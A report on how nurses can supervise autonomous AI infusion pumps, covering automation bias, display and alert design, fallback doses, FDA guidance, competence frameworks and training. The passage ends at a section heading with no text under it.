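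Besides design and staffing, differences between people matter, and a hospital can address some of them. In the wound experiment, everyone saw the same screen under the same conditions, but those with certified training accepted far fewer wrong recommendations. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, an article about responsibility for errors involving AI, concludes from earlier research that hospitals can reduce automation bias but cannot reliably eliminate it.

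"Automation bias" fairly describes how people treat a machine's output, but it does not explain why a particular nurse missed a particular fault. To explain that, an investigator needs to know what the screen showed, how many patients the nurse had, how often the pump had been right before, and whether the nurse had time to take a blood sample.

### From single decisions to a running pump

Nearly all of this research tests advice about one case at a time. The participant sees a patient, a photograph or a dose, and then makes a decision. A pump acts continuously, which changes what a nurse has to do to prevent harm.

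Researchers distinguish errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they fail to act because nothing prompted them. The experiments mostly measured errors of commission. A nurse supervising an autonomous pump is more at risk of errors of omission, because the pump keeps delivering a wrong dose until somebody stops it, whereas advice doesn't affect the patient until a clinician acts on it.

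Time also matters, but these experiments could not measure its effect. In the constructed case of the drifting sensor, the patient was still well at six hours but in danger at ten. A study of pumps would therefore need to record both whether the nurse noticed the problem and how long that took.

A continuous process gives the nurse more than one chance to notice a fault. Suppose each hourly check has a 20% chance of revealing it. If the checks were independent, the chance of still having missed the fault would be 26% after six hours (0.8⁶) and 11% after ten (0.8¹⁰).

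In practice, repeated looks are unlikely to be independent, and they help much less when each one starts from the last conclusion. A nurse who decides at 2 a.m. that the infection explains the rising dose will probably accept the same explanation at 3 and 4 a.m. Keith's care team likewise had a plausible explanation for one falsely high reading after another. A new nurse at the change of shift may be more likely to consider a different explanation.

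There is little evidence from nurses who already work with such systems. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, a November 2026 review of AI that can carry out tasks by itself, found 13 reports that met its criteria, but only two evaluated nurses and AI working together in live care. In *Working With AI and Robotic Systems While Preserving Clinical Judgement*, an October 2026 study of critical care nurses' views, 92% of participants had rarely or never used AI for clinical problems in intensive care, so they were mostly describing what they expected to do.

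Researchers could run a better test with existing simulators. They could give a nurse two patients and a full set of infusions, run the simulation for several hours, and introduce a slow sensor fault into one pump without warning. Most sessions would need to have no fault, so that the nurse did not come to expect one. The researchers could then measure how long the nurse took to notice the fault, what made the nurse suspicious, and how often the nurse overrode a pump that was working correctly.

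## What must the pump show, and how should it hand back control?

A busy nurse may look at a pump for only a few seconds, so a lot depends on what the screen shows. The main official guidance is FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023), which gives nonbinding recommendations to manufacturers of closed-loop devices, including automatic insulin systems and systems that adjust drugs to control blood pressure. FDA makes no specific recommendations on machine learning there, but it does ask manufacturers to describe how they trained a learned algorithm and on which patients.

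### What the screen needs to show

The FDA recommends showing the current dose and past doses, because a pump can hold a vital sign steady while the patient gets worse. In that case, no alarm sounds on the patient's monitor. A graph of past doses also makes repeated swings easy to see.

The screen should also show which mode the pump is in, how close the dose is to its limits and how good the sensor signal is. Sujan and colleagues (2020) add a projection of the patient's blood sugar and an indicator of the pump's uncertainty.

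Several of these items depend on the same sensor, so they can all be wrong together. The table returns to the hypothetical case of the drifting sensor. After ten hours, the display reads 8 mmol/L, the patient's true blood sugar is 3 mmol/L, and nobody has tested the patient's blood since the start. The dose limit, prediction and confidence figure in the table are invented.

| On the screen | What the nurse would see | Reason for suspicion? |
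|---|---|---|
| Blood sugar | 8.0, on target | No |
| Signal quality | Good, latest reading one minute old | No |
| Predicted blood sugar in an hour | 8.0 | No |
| Confidence in the dose | 95% | No |
| Distance from the limit | 4 units/h, maximum 6 | Slight |
| Dose history | 2 units/h ten hours ago, 4 now | Yes |
| Last separate blood test | 8.0, ten hours ago | Yes |

The dose history and the time of the last blood test should therefore appear next to the blood sugar reading, so a nurse can see them without opening another screen. Signal quality is still worth showing because it reveals a frozen or missing signal.

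Predictions are more useful if the screen keeps showing the old ones, so that nurses can compare them with the actual readings. Suppose the pump predicted at 1 a.m. that blood sugar would be 10 mmol/L by 2 a.m., and the reading at 2 a.m. is 14. Something the software assumes about the patient is wrong, perhaps because insulin is leaking or a doctor has started steroids.

### What a 70% confidence figure means

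Sujan and colleagues give the example of a pump that doses insulin from a sliding scale, a table that sets a rate for each range of blood sugar. The software calculates a 70% probability, based on the patient's response so far, that the patient needs a different scale. The pump changes the scale and turns on an "uncertainty marker" to alert staff.

A nurse who sees the 70% figure can infer that the choice was fairly close and that this is a good time to take a blood sample and look at the patient. The figure does not mean that the patient has a 70% chance of doing well or a 30% risk of harm. The software probably calculates it as though the sensor readings were correct, in which case it also leaves out sensor faults.

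Even if the figure is right, changing the scale may be the worse choice. Suppose the new scale gives more insulin. Call the harm from a needless change L, because it could push blood sugar too low. Call the harm from wrongly staying on the old scale H, because it would leave blood sugar too high. Then:

expected harm of changing = 0.3 × L

expected harm of staying = 0.7 × H

Changing the scale is worse if L is more than about 2.3 times H, which is quite possible because very low blood sugar can damage the brain within hours. But in the SAM example, the pump has already changed the scale when the marker appears, so the change stays in effect if nobody notices the marker. Before a large increase in insulin, staying on the old scale until a nurse had checked the patient's blood would be safer.

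A confidence figure also has to be well calibrated, meaning that about 70 of every 100 decisions marked 70% turn out to be right. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with AI help, cites research showing that modern neural networks are often confident and wrong, and a medical study in which confidence scores improved diagnosis. For a pump, calibration is hard to check in real patients, because once the scale has changed nobody can see what would have happened on the old one. A manufacturer could run both scales on simulated patients instead.

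### Do explanations help staff reject a bad dose?

In the SAM team's example of automation bias, the pump explains its decisions and a trained nurse spots the mistake. Experiments with intensive care doctors provide little evidence that such explanations help.

In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 doctors to choose doses of fluid and a vasopressor for 16 patients each, on a computer. For some patients the doctors saw an AI recommendation, and for others they also saw which patient data had influenced it most. The recommendation shifted fluid doses by an average of 90 ml an hour on its own and 85 ml an hour with the explanation. The shift in vasopressor doses was the same either way. The study did not compare safe advice with dangerous advice, so it shows only that this simple explanation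 did not make the AI more persuasive.

The dosing experiment by Festor and colleagues did include dangerous advice. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, analysed where 19 of its doctors looked. Beside each recommended dose, the screen showed four explanations:

- how much better the dose scored than the alternatives;
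- how it was expected to change the patient's risk of dying;
- the five pieces of patient data that counted most;
- the three past cases that had most influenced the system.

Doctors paid more attention to the screen when a dose was dangerous, and almost all of the extra attention went to the recommendation itself. The explanations received an average of 75 fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one spot) for safe doses and 94 for dangerous ones, but the study was too small to rule out chance as the reason for the difference. Every doctor saw all four explanations every time, so nobody knows how many dangerous doses these doctors would have stopped without the explanations.

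The doctors rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness overall, but their rating of each type did not match how much they had looked at it. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) similarly found that users valued the explanations and looked at them, but accepted about as much of the advice as they did without them. A hospital should therefore not choose a pump's display by asking staff which one they prefer.

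Other studies also found no clear benefit from explaining an AI's advice. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes a study of 457 clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure. A biased AI with explanations lowered their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations did not help them recognise the bias. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment outside intensive care, people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the experiment by Morey and his colleagues, annotating the AI's predictions also made no significant difference.

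*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) concludes from the clinical research that explanations change how much weight clinicians give to AI advice but don't necessarily help them tell good advice from bad. It describes experiments on skin diagnosis in which explanations increased automation bias among lay people, while experienced doctors resisted wrong advice better. An explanation may therefore be riskier for a new nurse than for an experienced one.

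When a sensor drifts, the pump's explanation can mislead the nurse even if it accurately describes what the software did, such as "Blood sugar was rising, so the dose went up." The nurse needs to know that the reading is wrong, but the software has no information about that.

*AI, Take the Wheel* found that people switched appropriately between their own answer and the AI's 12% more often when the explanation pointed to specific evidence in the question. The paper also cites research in which explanations helped by showing where the AI might fail. For a pump, the equivalent might be a short list of what the dose depends on, such as "Assumes tube feed running. Assumes sensor accurate, last checked ten hours ago." A nurse could check the feed at once and the sensor within minutes. Nobody has yet tested this with an autonomous pump.

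### Changing a dose instead of rejecting it

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026), the newest study of dosing advice, tested how to present a recommendation. The researchers gave 228 US critical care doctors up to six difficult sepsis cases each. A panel of five experts had already scored every possible treatment.

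| What the doctors saw | Choices that were optimal | If they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

No format was significantly better than working without AI, but a single recommendation was significantly better than a list of treatments to avoid. This is surprising, because the single recommendation was usually not the best treatment. When it was poor, doctors often chose a treatment with slightly more or less fluid or vasopressor, and these choices were much more likely to be optimal than those further from the recommendation.

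A nurse supervising a pump should be able to make similar adjustments, such as lowering the maximum rate for the next hour or asking for a smaller increase. If the only choices are to accept the dose or stop the pump, a nurse with a mild doubt will probably accept it.

The study also found some automation bias. Doctors with AI advice chose the exact treatment it recommended 26.8% of the time, compared with 8.0% for doctors without AI, and the increase was about as large for poor advice as for good. The doctors had time to think, taking a median of 106 seconds per case. Nothing happened to the patient until they decided, whereas an autonomous pump would already be giving the dose.

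### When should the pump ask for help?

Sujan and colleagues break a handover into four decisions: when to hand over, to whom, what information to pass on and how. The University of York's *1.2.1 Considering human-machine interaction* gives an example from the SAM project. When the pump predicts that it will not be able to control the patient's blood sugar, it puts an alert on the electronic record, sounds an alarm and prompts the nurse to take over. The nurse can then see the reason for the alert, the pump's past doses and its projection.

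Deciding when to alert staff is difficult. In the SAM educator's example, the insulin rate has reached its maximum of 4 ml an hour, and 15 minutes later blood sugar is still 25. The FDA recommends alerting staff when the rate has stayed at its maximum "for longer than expected" without reaching the goal, but the manufacturer has to decide how long that is.

Fifteen minutes is probably too short. Suppose the pump predicts that the maximum rate will lower this patient's blood sugar by 3 mmol/L an hour. After 15 minutes it should have fallen from 25 to about 24.3, which would be hard to tell from normal variation in the readings. After an hour it should be 22, so if it is still 25, something is wrong.

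The educator also asked whether the pump should raise the rate to 6, then 8, then 12. It should not do so by itself, because the cause may be a leak, a worsening infection or a false reading like Keith's, and more insulin would help only with the infection. Because the SAM pump selects its own limits, it needs a rule that stops it from raising a limit it has reached. A member of staff should check the line, the syringe and a separate blood sample, then decide whether to raise the limit.

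### Why early warnings cost false alarms

Sujan and colleagues ask whether the pump should warn staff only after it has failed to control blood sugar, or much sooner, so that they can prepare to take over. An early warning gives the nurse more time, but it is harder to tell a real problem from a temporary one that early.

Suppose a pump runs for 1,000 shifts and has a real problem in 10 of them. Each type of alert catches 9 of those 10.

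| | Early alert | Late alert |
|---|---|---|
| Time left to act | 2 hours | 20 minutes |
| Share of the 990 normal shifts with a false alarm | 10% | 1% |
| False alarms | 99 | About 10 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 8% | About 47% |

With the early alert, a nurse who goes to the pump will find nothing wrong 11 times out of 12. The nurse might understandably start finishing other tasks before checking the pump.

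Alarm fatigue is when staff respond to alarms more slowly or less often because there are so many. Sujan and colleagues (2022) cite an estimate that an intensive care professional can be exposed to more than 1,000 alarms in a shift, or about one every 43 seconds over 12 hours. At that rate, a new pump's alarms would compete with many others for the nurse's attention. The estimate covers all the equipment in the unit, so it does not show how many alarms come from pumps or how many pump alarms staff miss.

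The University of York's *1.3.1 Validation of safety requirements* calls for a clear rule about when the pump raises an alert, and for a design that avoids alert fatigue. It does not specify how many alerts are too many. A hospital could run a trial to measure how many alerts occur per patient per shift and what share of them lead a nurse to change something.

The usual compromise is to give alarms different priorities, as industrial control rooms do. An early warning could appear silently on the screen for the nurse to see on the next visit, while a sound would mean that someone needs to come now. But a nurse who is busy elsewhere will not see the silent warning, so it cannot be the only protection against a serious fault.

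### Who needs to know, and what

The pump should normally alert the bedside nurse, but when that nurse is on a break, it must be able to alert whoever is covering. The nurse can't resolve every problem alone. For example, a doctor may have to approve the dose if the patient needs more insulin than the limit allows. In the simulation by Festor and colleagues, doctors wanted a second opinion in 40% of cases before they saw the AI's recommendation and in 57% after they saw a dangerous one. A nurse who is working alone at night and doubts a dose should also be able to get a second opinion.

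The alert has to reach people through a channel that works. Mamdani and colleagues report that few US hospitals have connected their pumps to electronic records, so most could not send alerts through the record, as in the SAM example. A sound at the bedside reaches anyone nearby, but it adds to the noise, and a nurse in another room may not hear it. A text message can reach a doctor elsewhere, who then has to rely on someone at the bedside to act.

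For the takeover itself, the FDA recommends showing:

- why the pump changed mode and how to solve the problem;
- how much drug it gave while it was in control;
- the history of the patient's vital signs.

The amount of insulin already given matters because some of it may not have taken full effect yet, and a nurse who saw only a blood sugar of 25 might give an extra dose. In the educator's example, the message could be: "Insulin at maximum (4 ml/h) for 60 minutes. Blood sugar 25, expected 22. Check line and syringe. Take blood sample." The nurse can act on this without knowing how the algorithm works.

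The same problem arises when the pump takes control again. It has no record of a dose that a nurse gave with a separate syringe. The FDA therefore recommends that, before automatic control resumes, the device prompt staff for details of any treatment they have given.

### How long does a takeover take?

Nobody has measured how long nurses take to resume control from an autonomous pump, so the nearest figures come from driving. Sujan and colleagues cite a 2013 study showing that drivers can need up to 8 seconds to take back full control of an automated car, particularly if distracted. On a motorway, the car may travel more than 200 metres in that time.

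A nurse would probably take much longer. The driver is already in the seat and can see the road, while the nurse may be in another room, helping a colleague turn a patient. The time needed is roughly:

time to notice + time to reach the bed + time to find the problem + time for the new dose to work

Suppose a nurse takes one minute to notice the alarm, four to get to the bed and five to find the problem. With insulin, this ten-minute delay will often be acceptable. With noradrenaline, a change to the infusion then takes another three to five minutes to work, so the patient could have dangerously low blood pressure for about a quarter of an hour. A pump that controls blood pressure therefore has to give an earlier warning or be able to continue safely by itself.

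Sujan and colleagues report that Waymo, which develops self-driving cars, concluded that human drivers could not be relied on to take over fast enough and should eventually be removed from the task. A hospital can't remove the nurse, who looks after the patient as well as the pump, but it can avoid pumps whose safety depends on a nurse responding within seconds.

### An alert that nobody answers

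If nobody responds, the pump still has to give some dose, even if that dose is zero. The FDA uses the term "fallback mode" for the state a device enters when it detects a fault and stops normal operation. A pump that reaches its limit may not have a fault, but it also needs a fallback dose.

This timeline continues the educator's example, using invented times and an expected fall in blood sugar of 3 mmol/L an hour. The reading stays at 25 mmol/L throughout.

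| Time | Expected blood sugar | What the pump does | Who gets the alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 02:00 | 25 | Reaches its maximum of 4 ml/h and marks this on the screen | Nobody |
| 02:30 | 23.5 | Stays at 4 ml/h | Bedside nurse, by silent message |
| 03:00 | 22 | Stays at 4 ml/h and asks for a takeover | Bedside nurse, by audible alarm |
| 03:05 | | Stays at 4 ml/h | A second nurse as well |
| 03:15 | | Stays at 4 ml/h | Nurse in charge and doctor as well |
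| 03:30 | | Drops to a preset 2 ml/h and keeps the alarm on | All of them |

By 03:30 the patient has received 6 ml of insulin solution since the rate reached its maximum. If the pump had instead raised the rate to 6, 8 and then 12 ml an hour at 15-minute intervals, the patient would have received 13.5 ml. The extra 7.5 ml could be fatal if the reading of 25 was false.

The drop to 2 ml an hour is debatable. If blood sugar really is 25, a lower dose will let it rise further. But high blood sugar usually does its damage more slowly than very low blood sugar, so the lower dose gives staff more time if the reading is wrong. The clinical team should choose the preset rate for each patient and review it when the patient's condition changes.

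The right fallback also depends on the drug:

| Fallback | When it may be reasonable | When it may be dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the last rate | A brief loss of signal in a stable patient | The last rate was a short burst at a high dose |
| Change to a preset rate | The patient's needs are steady and staff have reviewed the rate recently | The patient has become much sicker or has stopped feeding |
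| Stop the drug | Insulin, when blood sugar is low or falling fast | A vasopressor that is keeping up blood pressure |

OpenAPS, an insulin system that people with diabetes use at home, builds the fallback into ordinary dosing in two ways. It sets temporary rates that expire on their own, after which the pump returns to its normal schedule. It also chooses each temporary rate so that the person is likely to stay in a safe range even if neither the system nor the user does anything more. A hospital pump could do the same, so that a high dose would expire unless the software or a nurse renewed it. This would work less well in intensive care, where a patient's needs can change so fast that no normal schedule stays safe for long.

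The other example is Beta Bionics' *iLet Bionic Pancreas System*, whose algorithm can give at most 3 units of insulin in response to sensor readings at each five-minute step. That cap alone would still allow 36 units in an hour, which is one reason the FDA suggests that manufacturers also consider limiting the total over time. The iLet can also suspend insulin for as long as the sensor shows low blood sugar. This protects the patient if the reading is right, but a sensor stuck on a low reading could leave the patient without insulin until someone noticed. A long suspension should therefore set off an alert too.

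The FDA says no fallback should get in the way of a user taking over. Manufacturers should also consider how quickly the user can react, and whether they have the training and access to the pump's settings to respond safely. For example, an agency nurse without the passcode may be unable to take over even if the alert is good.

### What manufacturers should test and explain

If a device's instructions rely on the user to recognise an unsafe condition and step in, the FDA recommends that the manufacturer provide test results showing that this protection is adequate. A sentence in the manual such as "the nurse must monitor the patient at all times" would not be enough. The FDA also recommends that manufacturers check that users can carry out the tasks a fallback mode requires of them.

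Most of this testing can be done in a simulator, but the FDA warns that people's mistakes with automation are hard to predict, so some tests may have to be done during real clinical use. The tests should check for complacency and automation bias, and participants should get the same training as real users. Otherwise a manufacturer could show that specially coached nurses catch a fault, then sell the pump to hospitals that give staff only a short demonstration.

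The FDA recommends teaching users what can affect the pump's performance, how its modes work and how to switch out of automatic control. Users should also learn to recognise when the pump is close to its limits, such as when it is giving the maximum dose and the patient is not responding. The FDA also suggests that trainees may need to experience automation failures, missing alerts and their own complacency in practice sessions.

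The labelling, which includes the instructions for use, should describe the patients and conditions for which the manufacturer has validated the device. This is the nearest thing a nurse will have to a written design envelope. It should also explain:

- how the device works, in enough detail for users to recognise when it is reaching its limits;
- what it does not do for the patient, and what staff remain responsible for;
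- what triggers each alarm and fallback mode, and how staff should respond;
- how to check the modes and safety features after a software update.

Checking the safety features after an update would show whether the alarm still sounds, but it would not reveal a loss of accuracy like ADIVA's.

The guidance contains almost no numbers. It does not set a maximum false-alarm rate, a time within which a nurse must be able to take over, or a share of faults that nurses must catch in testing. A hospital considering a pump should ask the manufacturer for all three figures and for the number of patients each nurse had during the tests.

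## What does a supervising nurse need to know and be able to do?

A manufacturer can describe a pump's limits in its instructions, but the hospital must check whether each nurse can act on them at the bedside. To do that, it needs a list of competences, and nobody seems to have published one for autonomous infusion pumps. Other kinds of AI have a similar gap. UCLPartners' *Implication of AI on the NHS Workforce* (2026), a report on health service staff in London, describes a growing emphasis on oversight, validation and professional judgement. It adds that many of these changes are happening ahead of workforce planning and formal capability frameworks.

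### Seven competences an assessor can observe

A competence is useful for assessment only if two people watching the same nurse would agree on whether the nurse had shown it. They would probably disagree about whether the nurse "understands AI", but they would agree about whether the nurse took blood from another vessel and compared the result with the display.

The seven competences below are based on the ways an insulin pump can fail and on what the FDA recommends users learn. Most of the examples use the hypothetical case of the drifting sensor, in which, after six hours, the display reads 8 mmol/L, the patient's true blood sugar is 5, and the pump has raised the insulin from 2 to 3 units an hour. The details of the pump's instructions are also invented.

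| Competence | Adequate | Inadequate |
|---|---|---|
| State what the pump controls and from which measurements | "It changes the insulin rate, using the glucose sensor in the central line. It has no information about the feed." | "It controls the blood sugar." |
| Say which patients fall outside the design envelope | When the patient starts noradrenaline, finds that the maker never tested the sensor with vasopressors and asks the doctor whether to return to manual dosing | Confirms at the start that the patient is an adult who needs insulin, and never reconsiders |
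| Recognise named failure patterns | Sees the dose rise while the display stays at 8, and names sensor drift and worsening infection as possible causes | Writes "blood sugar stable" |
| Verify independently | Takes blood from another vessel, gets 5, and reports a gap of 3 from the display | Gets 5 and records it as a normal result |
| Decide whether to watch, override or stop | Ends automatic control, because every new dose would depend on a faulty sensor | Lowers the rate to 2 but leaves automatic control on |
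| Take over | Checks how much insulin the pump has given, sets a manual rate that suits a blood sugar of 5, and plans the next blood test | Copies the pump's last rate and plans no further test |
| Report the event | Reports both readings, the times, the doses and the software version, and keeps the sensor for examination | Replaces the sensor and reports nothing, because the patient is fine |

A supervising nurse needs to know that the pump controls only the flow of insulin. It adjusts that flow to reach a target sensor reading and does not control blood sugar directly. A nurse who understands this has a reason to check the reading.

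A nurse who lowers the rate but leaves automatic control on has changed only the current dose. The software may raise it again at its next calculation, perhaps 12 minutes later. This mistake could not happen with software that only recommends doses, because a doctor who rejects a recommended dose doesn't have to do anything else to prevent it.

To protect the patient from the drifting sensor, a nurse has to recognise the pattern, verify it, decide correctly and take over safely. If a nurse gets each step right 90% of the time, and success at one step does not affect the others, the nurse will handle only 66% of these faults correctly (0.9⁴). A hospital that tested each skill separately could still pass this nurse with 90% on every test, so at least one assessment should cover the whole sequence.

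### Deciding whether to watch, override or stop

A blood sample usually settles the decision. Suppose the nurse in the constructed case has noticed the rising dose and tests the patient's blood:

- **The result is 8.** The display is right and the patient needs more insulin than before. The nurse leaves the pump running and asks a doctor to find out why.
- **The result is 5.** The sensor is wrong. The nurse ends automatic control.
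- **The result is 3.** The nurse stops the insulin at once, treats the low blood sugar and calls for help.

The nurse can usually test first and decide afterwards, because the pump delivers little insulin during the wait. If the result takes five minutes, a pump running at 3 units an hour delivers 0.25 units in that time. If the patient is sweating or newly confused, it makes sense to pause the insulin before testing, because a five-minute pause withholds only 0.25 units.

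Noradrenaline differs from insulin because a patient who depends on it could die after five minutes without it, so the nurse needs a manual rate ready before ending automatic control. Good judgement with an insulin pump is therefore not enough to show that a nurse can supervise a pump that controls blood pressure.

Watching is sometimes the right decision, so an assessment has to include cases in which the pump is working correctly. Otherwise a nurse who stopped it every time could pass. Unnecessary stops are a risk, as the doctors in the simulation by Festor and colleagues showed.

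A nurse can also make the right decision but be unable to carry it out. Abu Assab, Al Bahar and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 health professionals for *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*. One, an intensive care nurse, described how hard it is to challenge a doctor's order that relied on AI and said that nurses "carry risk but not authority". If nurses on a unit need a doctor's agreement to pause insulin, an assessment that lets them pause it without that agreement will overstate how well they can protect a patient there.

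### How much AI theory does a nurse need?

Most of the seven competences depend on knowing this particular pump's sensor, modes and limits, and which patients its makers tested it on. That knowledge can go out of date when the hospital updates the software or buys another model. General knowledge of AI lasts longer and applies to more devices, but people disagree about how much of it a nurse needs.

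The SAM project recommended a "baseline understanding" of AI, but its interviews provide limited evidence of what that should include, because few participants were nurses and none had used an autonomous infusion pump.

A consultant neurologist in the Jordanian study saw no need to understand the code, but wanted to know what data an algorithm had learned from, what it could and could not do, and how to evaluate its output. Misra, Keane and Hogg (2024) similarly think that all clinicians need a basic understanding of AI, which they could gain in a few hours, and that most also need training on the specific products they use.

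Even a few hours of training would be new for many nurses. *NAVIGATE‐AI Nursing Framework* (Alqaisi, Darwish and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 389 nurses in Iran, 94.3% of whom had received no AI training.

Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence literacy in nursing*, treat theoretical knowledge as the foundation of AI literacy. This knowledge includes how AI works, its algorithmic logic, the conditions in which it applies and its risks. They think a nurse who knows AI only as a user will struggle to interpret its recommendations, and cite a study in which some nursing students operated an AI system skilfully but had great difficulty explaining the basis of its advice.

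That study shows a gap in understanding, but not that closing the gap would help nurses catch errors. Li and colleagues themselves caution that research has not yet established a direct link between AI literacy and patient safety. The wound experiments and the work of Morey and colleagues suggest that knowledge of the clinical task matters more than familiarity with AI tools, but neither compared nurses who had studied AI theory with nurses who had not.

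The best argument for teaching more theory is that no list of failures can be complete, and a nurse who understands the system might work out an unfamiliar failure. I find this convincing, but theory about feedback would help most. If the thermometer in a thermostat reads five degrees too high, the room gets cold while the display stays at the chosen temperature. A nurse who can work that out can also work out what a drifting glucose sensor does, without knowing any machine learning.

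A practical way to choose the general content is to ask whether knowing it would change what a nurse does:

| General idea | What the nurse does differently |
|---|---|
| Software that learned from past patients may do worse with unfamiliar ones | Asks which patients it learned from, and checks an unusual patient more often |
| Software that adapts may depart from the unit's protocol for a good reason | Takes a blood sample before overriding an unexpected dose |
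| A confidence figure may assume that the sensor is accurate | Does the scheduled blood test even when the screen shows 95% |
| An update can change how the pump doses | Checks more often after an update |
| People check less after a machine has been right many times | Decides roughly what dose to expect before looking at the pump's |

A teacher could cover these five ideas in an afternoon. Knowing how a neural network is structured, or how reinforcement learning calculates its rewards, would not change anything in the right-hand column. The people who choose the hospital's pumps do need some of that knowledge.

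A senior oncology nurse in Jordan told Abu Assab and colleagues, "I cannot independently evaluate an algorithm." The nurse would trust a tool if the hospital had verified it. Relying on the hospital for this is sensible, but the hospital approves a pump for patients in general, and only someone at the bedside can judge whether it still suits the patient being treated.

For the same reason, nurses need information about training data in a form they can use. A plain description of the patients, such as a note that GLUCOSE covers only the first day after heart surgery, would be much more useful than the number of records.

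### What the nursing AI frameworks rest on

Several groups have tried to define what nurses or health staff should know about AI. *NAIL-G* (Ibrahim, Shahrour and colleagues, 2026) sets out five domains of AI literacy and governance for nursing. Alqaisi's team offers a seven-part memory aid for the bedside, and Li's team defines AI literacy through five attributes. Health Education England's *AI and Digital Healthcare Technologies capability framework*, for the English health service, lists statements such as "I can…" and "I am aware…" for people in different roles.

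| Framework | How its makers built it | How they checked it |
|---|---|---|
| Ibrahim and colleagues | One researcher selected 14 existing frameworks and guidance documents and took ideas from them | Co-authors reviewed the result, and the team traced each competency to a source |
| Alqaisi and colleagues | Two reviewers selected 14 publications, 11 of them reviews of other research | 31 people rated how relevant each part was |
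| Li and colleagues | Two researchers analysed 34 publications | The team compared and discussed its interpretations |
| Health Education England | The University of Manchester helped to develop it, using workshops and a survey | The workshops and survey gathered the views of those who took part |

These methods can show what experts and staff consider important, but not whether a nurse who meets the standard catches more failures. No published study seems to have tested that for any of the four.

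Alqaisi's team came closest to a formal check. They calculated the share of raters who called each part relevant or highly relevant. The average was 0.78, below the 0.90 they had set as a target beforehand. Human oversight scored highest, with 29 of the 31 raters, and understanding AI's limitations and biases scored lowest, with 21. That low score is weak evidence against teaching AI theory, since only one rater reported expertise in critical care nursing.

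The memory aid also has a practical flaw because its name, NAVIGATE-AI, does not match the initials of its seven parts, which are N, U, R, S, E, A and I. The raters saw it under the name NURSE-AI, but the team changed the name after finding that another publication had used it.

The measures suggested in the frameworks would not fill the gap either. Ibrahim and colleagues propose a six-to-eight-week trial in which students would complete a literacy questionnaire before and after a course and submit work they had done with AI. The main results would be questionnaire scores, the quality of the work and the share of safety checklists completed. Li and colleagues found no validated AI literacy test made for nurses. They describe two general tests, which use rating scales of 12 and 34 items, but a nurse could score well on both without being able to recognise a drifting sensor.

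### Why rules for advice do not fit a running dose

All four frameworks mainly describe AI that gives a person something to consider. Ibrahim's team defines AI tools as software that generates, summarises, classifies, predicts or recommends content. Alqaisi's team writes about "AI-supported recommendations". Li's team gives the example of software that warns that a patient is at high risk of a pressure ulcer, where a good nurse examines the patient before choosing the care. The English framework comes closer to automation, but Health Education England's *6.0 Artificial Intelligence* describes full automation of healthcare processes as less likely.

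Because an autonomous pump is already giving the dose, some of the frameworks' rules stop working.

For example, one of the measures in NAIL-G is the percentage of AI recommendations that staff verify independently. A nurse who tests the patient's blood every four hours verifies only three of the 60 rates that a pump might set in a 12-hour shift. Her score of 5% would suggest very poor supervision, even though her tests would have exposed the drifting sensor while the patient was still safe. A better measure for a pump is the longest time that a wrong dose could run before a planned check would reveal it, which here is about four hours.

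Alqaisi and colleagues' advice that nurses override AI recommendations when clinical signs contradict them has a more serious problem. With the drifting sensor, those signs would come late or, in a sedated patient, perhaps not at all, so a nurse who followed this rule alone could leave the pump running until the patient was in danger. Their framework also suggests considering independent verification in higher-risk situations, and for a pump that verification should come first.

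There is little guidance on taking over from the pump. The closest is in the English framework, under which users should know how to respond if an AI system fails or becomes inaccessible, and should start an alternative process. But the pump with the drifting sensor has not visibly failed, and the nurse has to decide to take over without being prompted. The framework also doesn't cover what makes this kind of takeover difficult, such as insulin still active from earlier doses.

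It also divides knowledge between roles in a way that would not suit a pump, because a nurse supervising one needs to know about automation bias far more than about computer vision. A bedside nurse counts as a "user", and Health Education England expects users to be able to define the sub-fields of AI, such as computer vision and expert systems. The statement that names automation bias applies to "drivers" and "embedders", such as digital leads, IT teams and clinical safety officers, although users do have to keep a "critical eye" and be aware that AI may influence their decisions.

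Other statements suit their roles better. Health Education England's *4.0 Human factors* makes drivers and embedders responsible for back-up arrangements when technology fails. This is reasonable because a nurse on a night shift cannot set up a manual insulin service alone. The page dates from February 2023 and was due for review a year later.

Parts of the frameworks would apply to a pump with little change. Alqaisi and colleagues suggest asking whether a tool's makers validated it in patients like one's own. A nurse supervising a pump would need to ask again whenever the patient's condition or treatment changed. Ibrahim and colleagues want staff to report AI incidents and near misses, and hospitals to track how long it takes to deal with them. A hospital could adopt both ideas now, but it would have to write its own standards for stopping a running dose and taking over safely.

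## Which training teaches staff to catch a failing pump?

The best-supported method is to expose staff to failures during practice sessions and then tell them which ones they missed. The evidence for this method comes from engineering students who supervised a simulated spacecraft. No published study seems to have tested it with nurses and infusion pumps, so the other evidence in this section comes from studies of drivers, online volunteers and doctors using chatbots.

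Current pump training covers loading, programming and menus. A nurse could master all three and still miss a drifting sensor. Of the seven competences set out earlier, this training would give nurses practice in little more than setting a manual rate after a takeover.

Sujan and colleagues argued in 2020 that staff need to be told about an AI system's likely weaknesses and what to look out for, as well as its accuracy. In the team's later interviews, a medical device developer thought the teaching methods might stay the same while the content changed completely, "almost like training someone to monitor a nuclear power plant". The team added that if a hospital relies on staff to notice problems with AI, staff need to demonstrate that they can.

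### Telling staff about the limits

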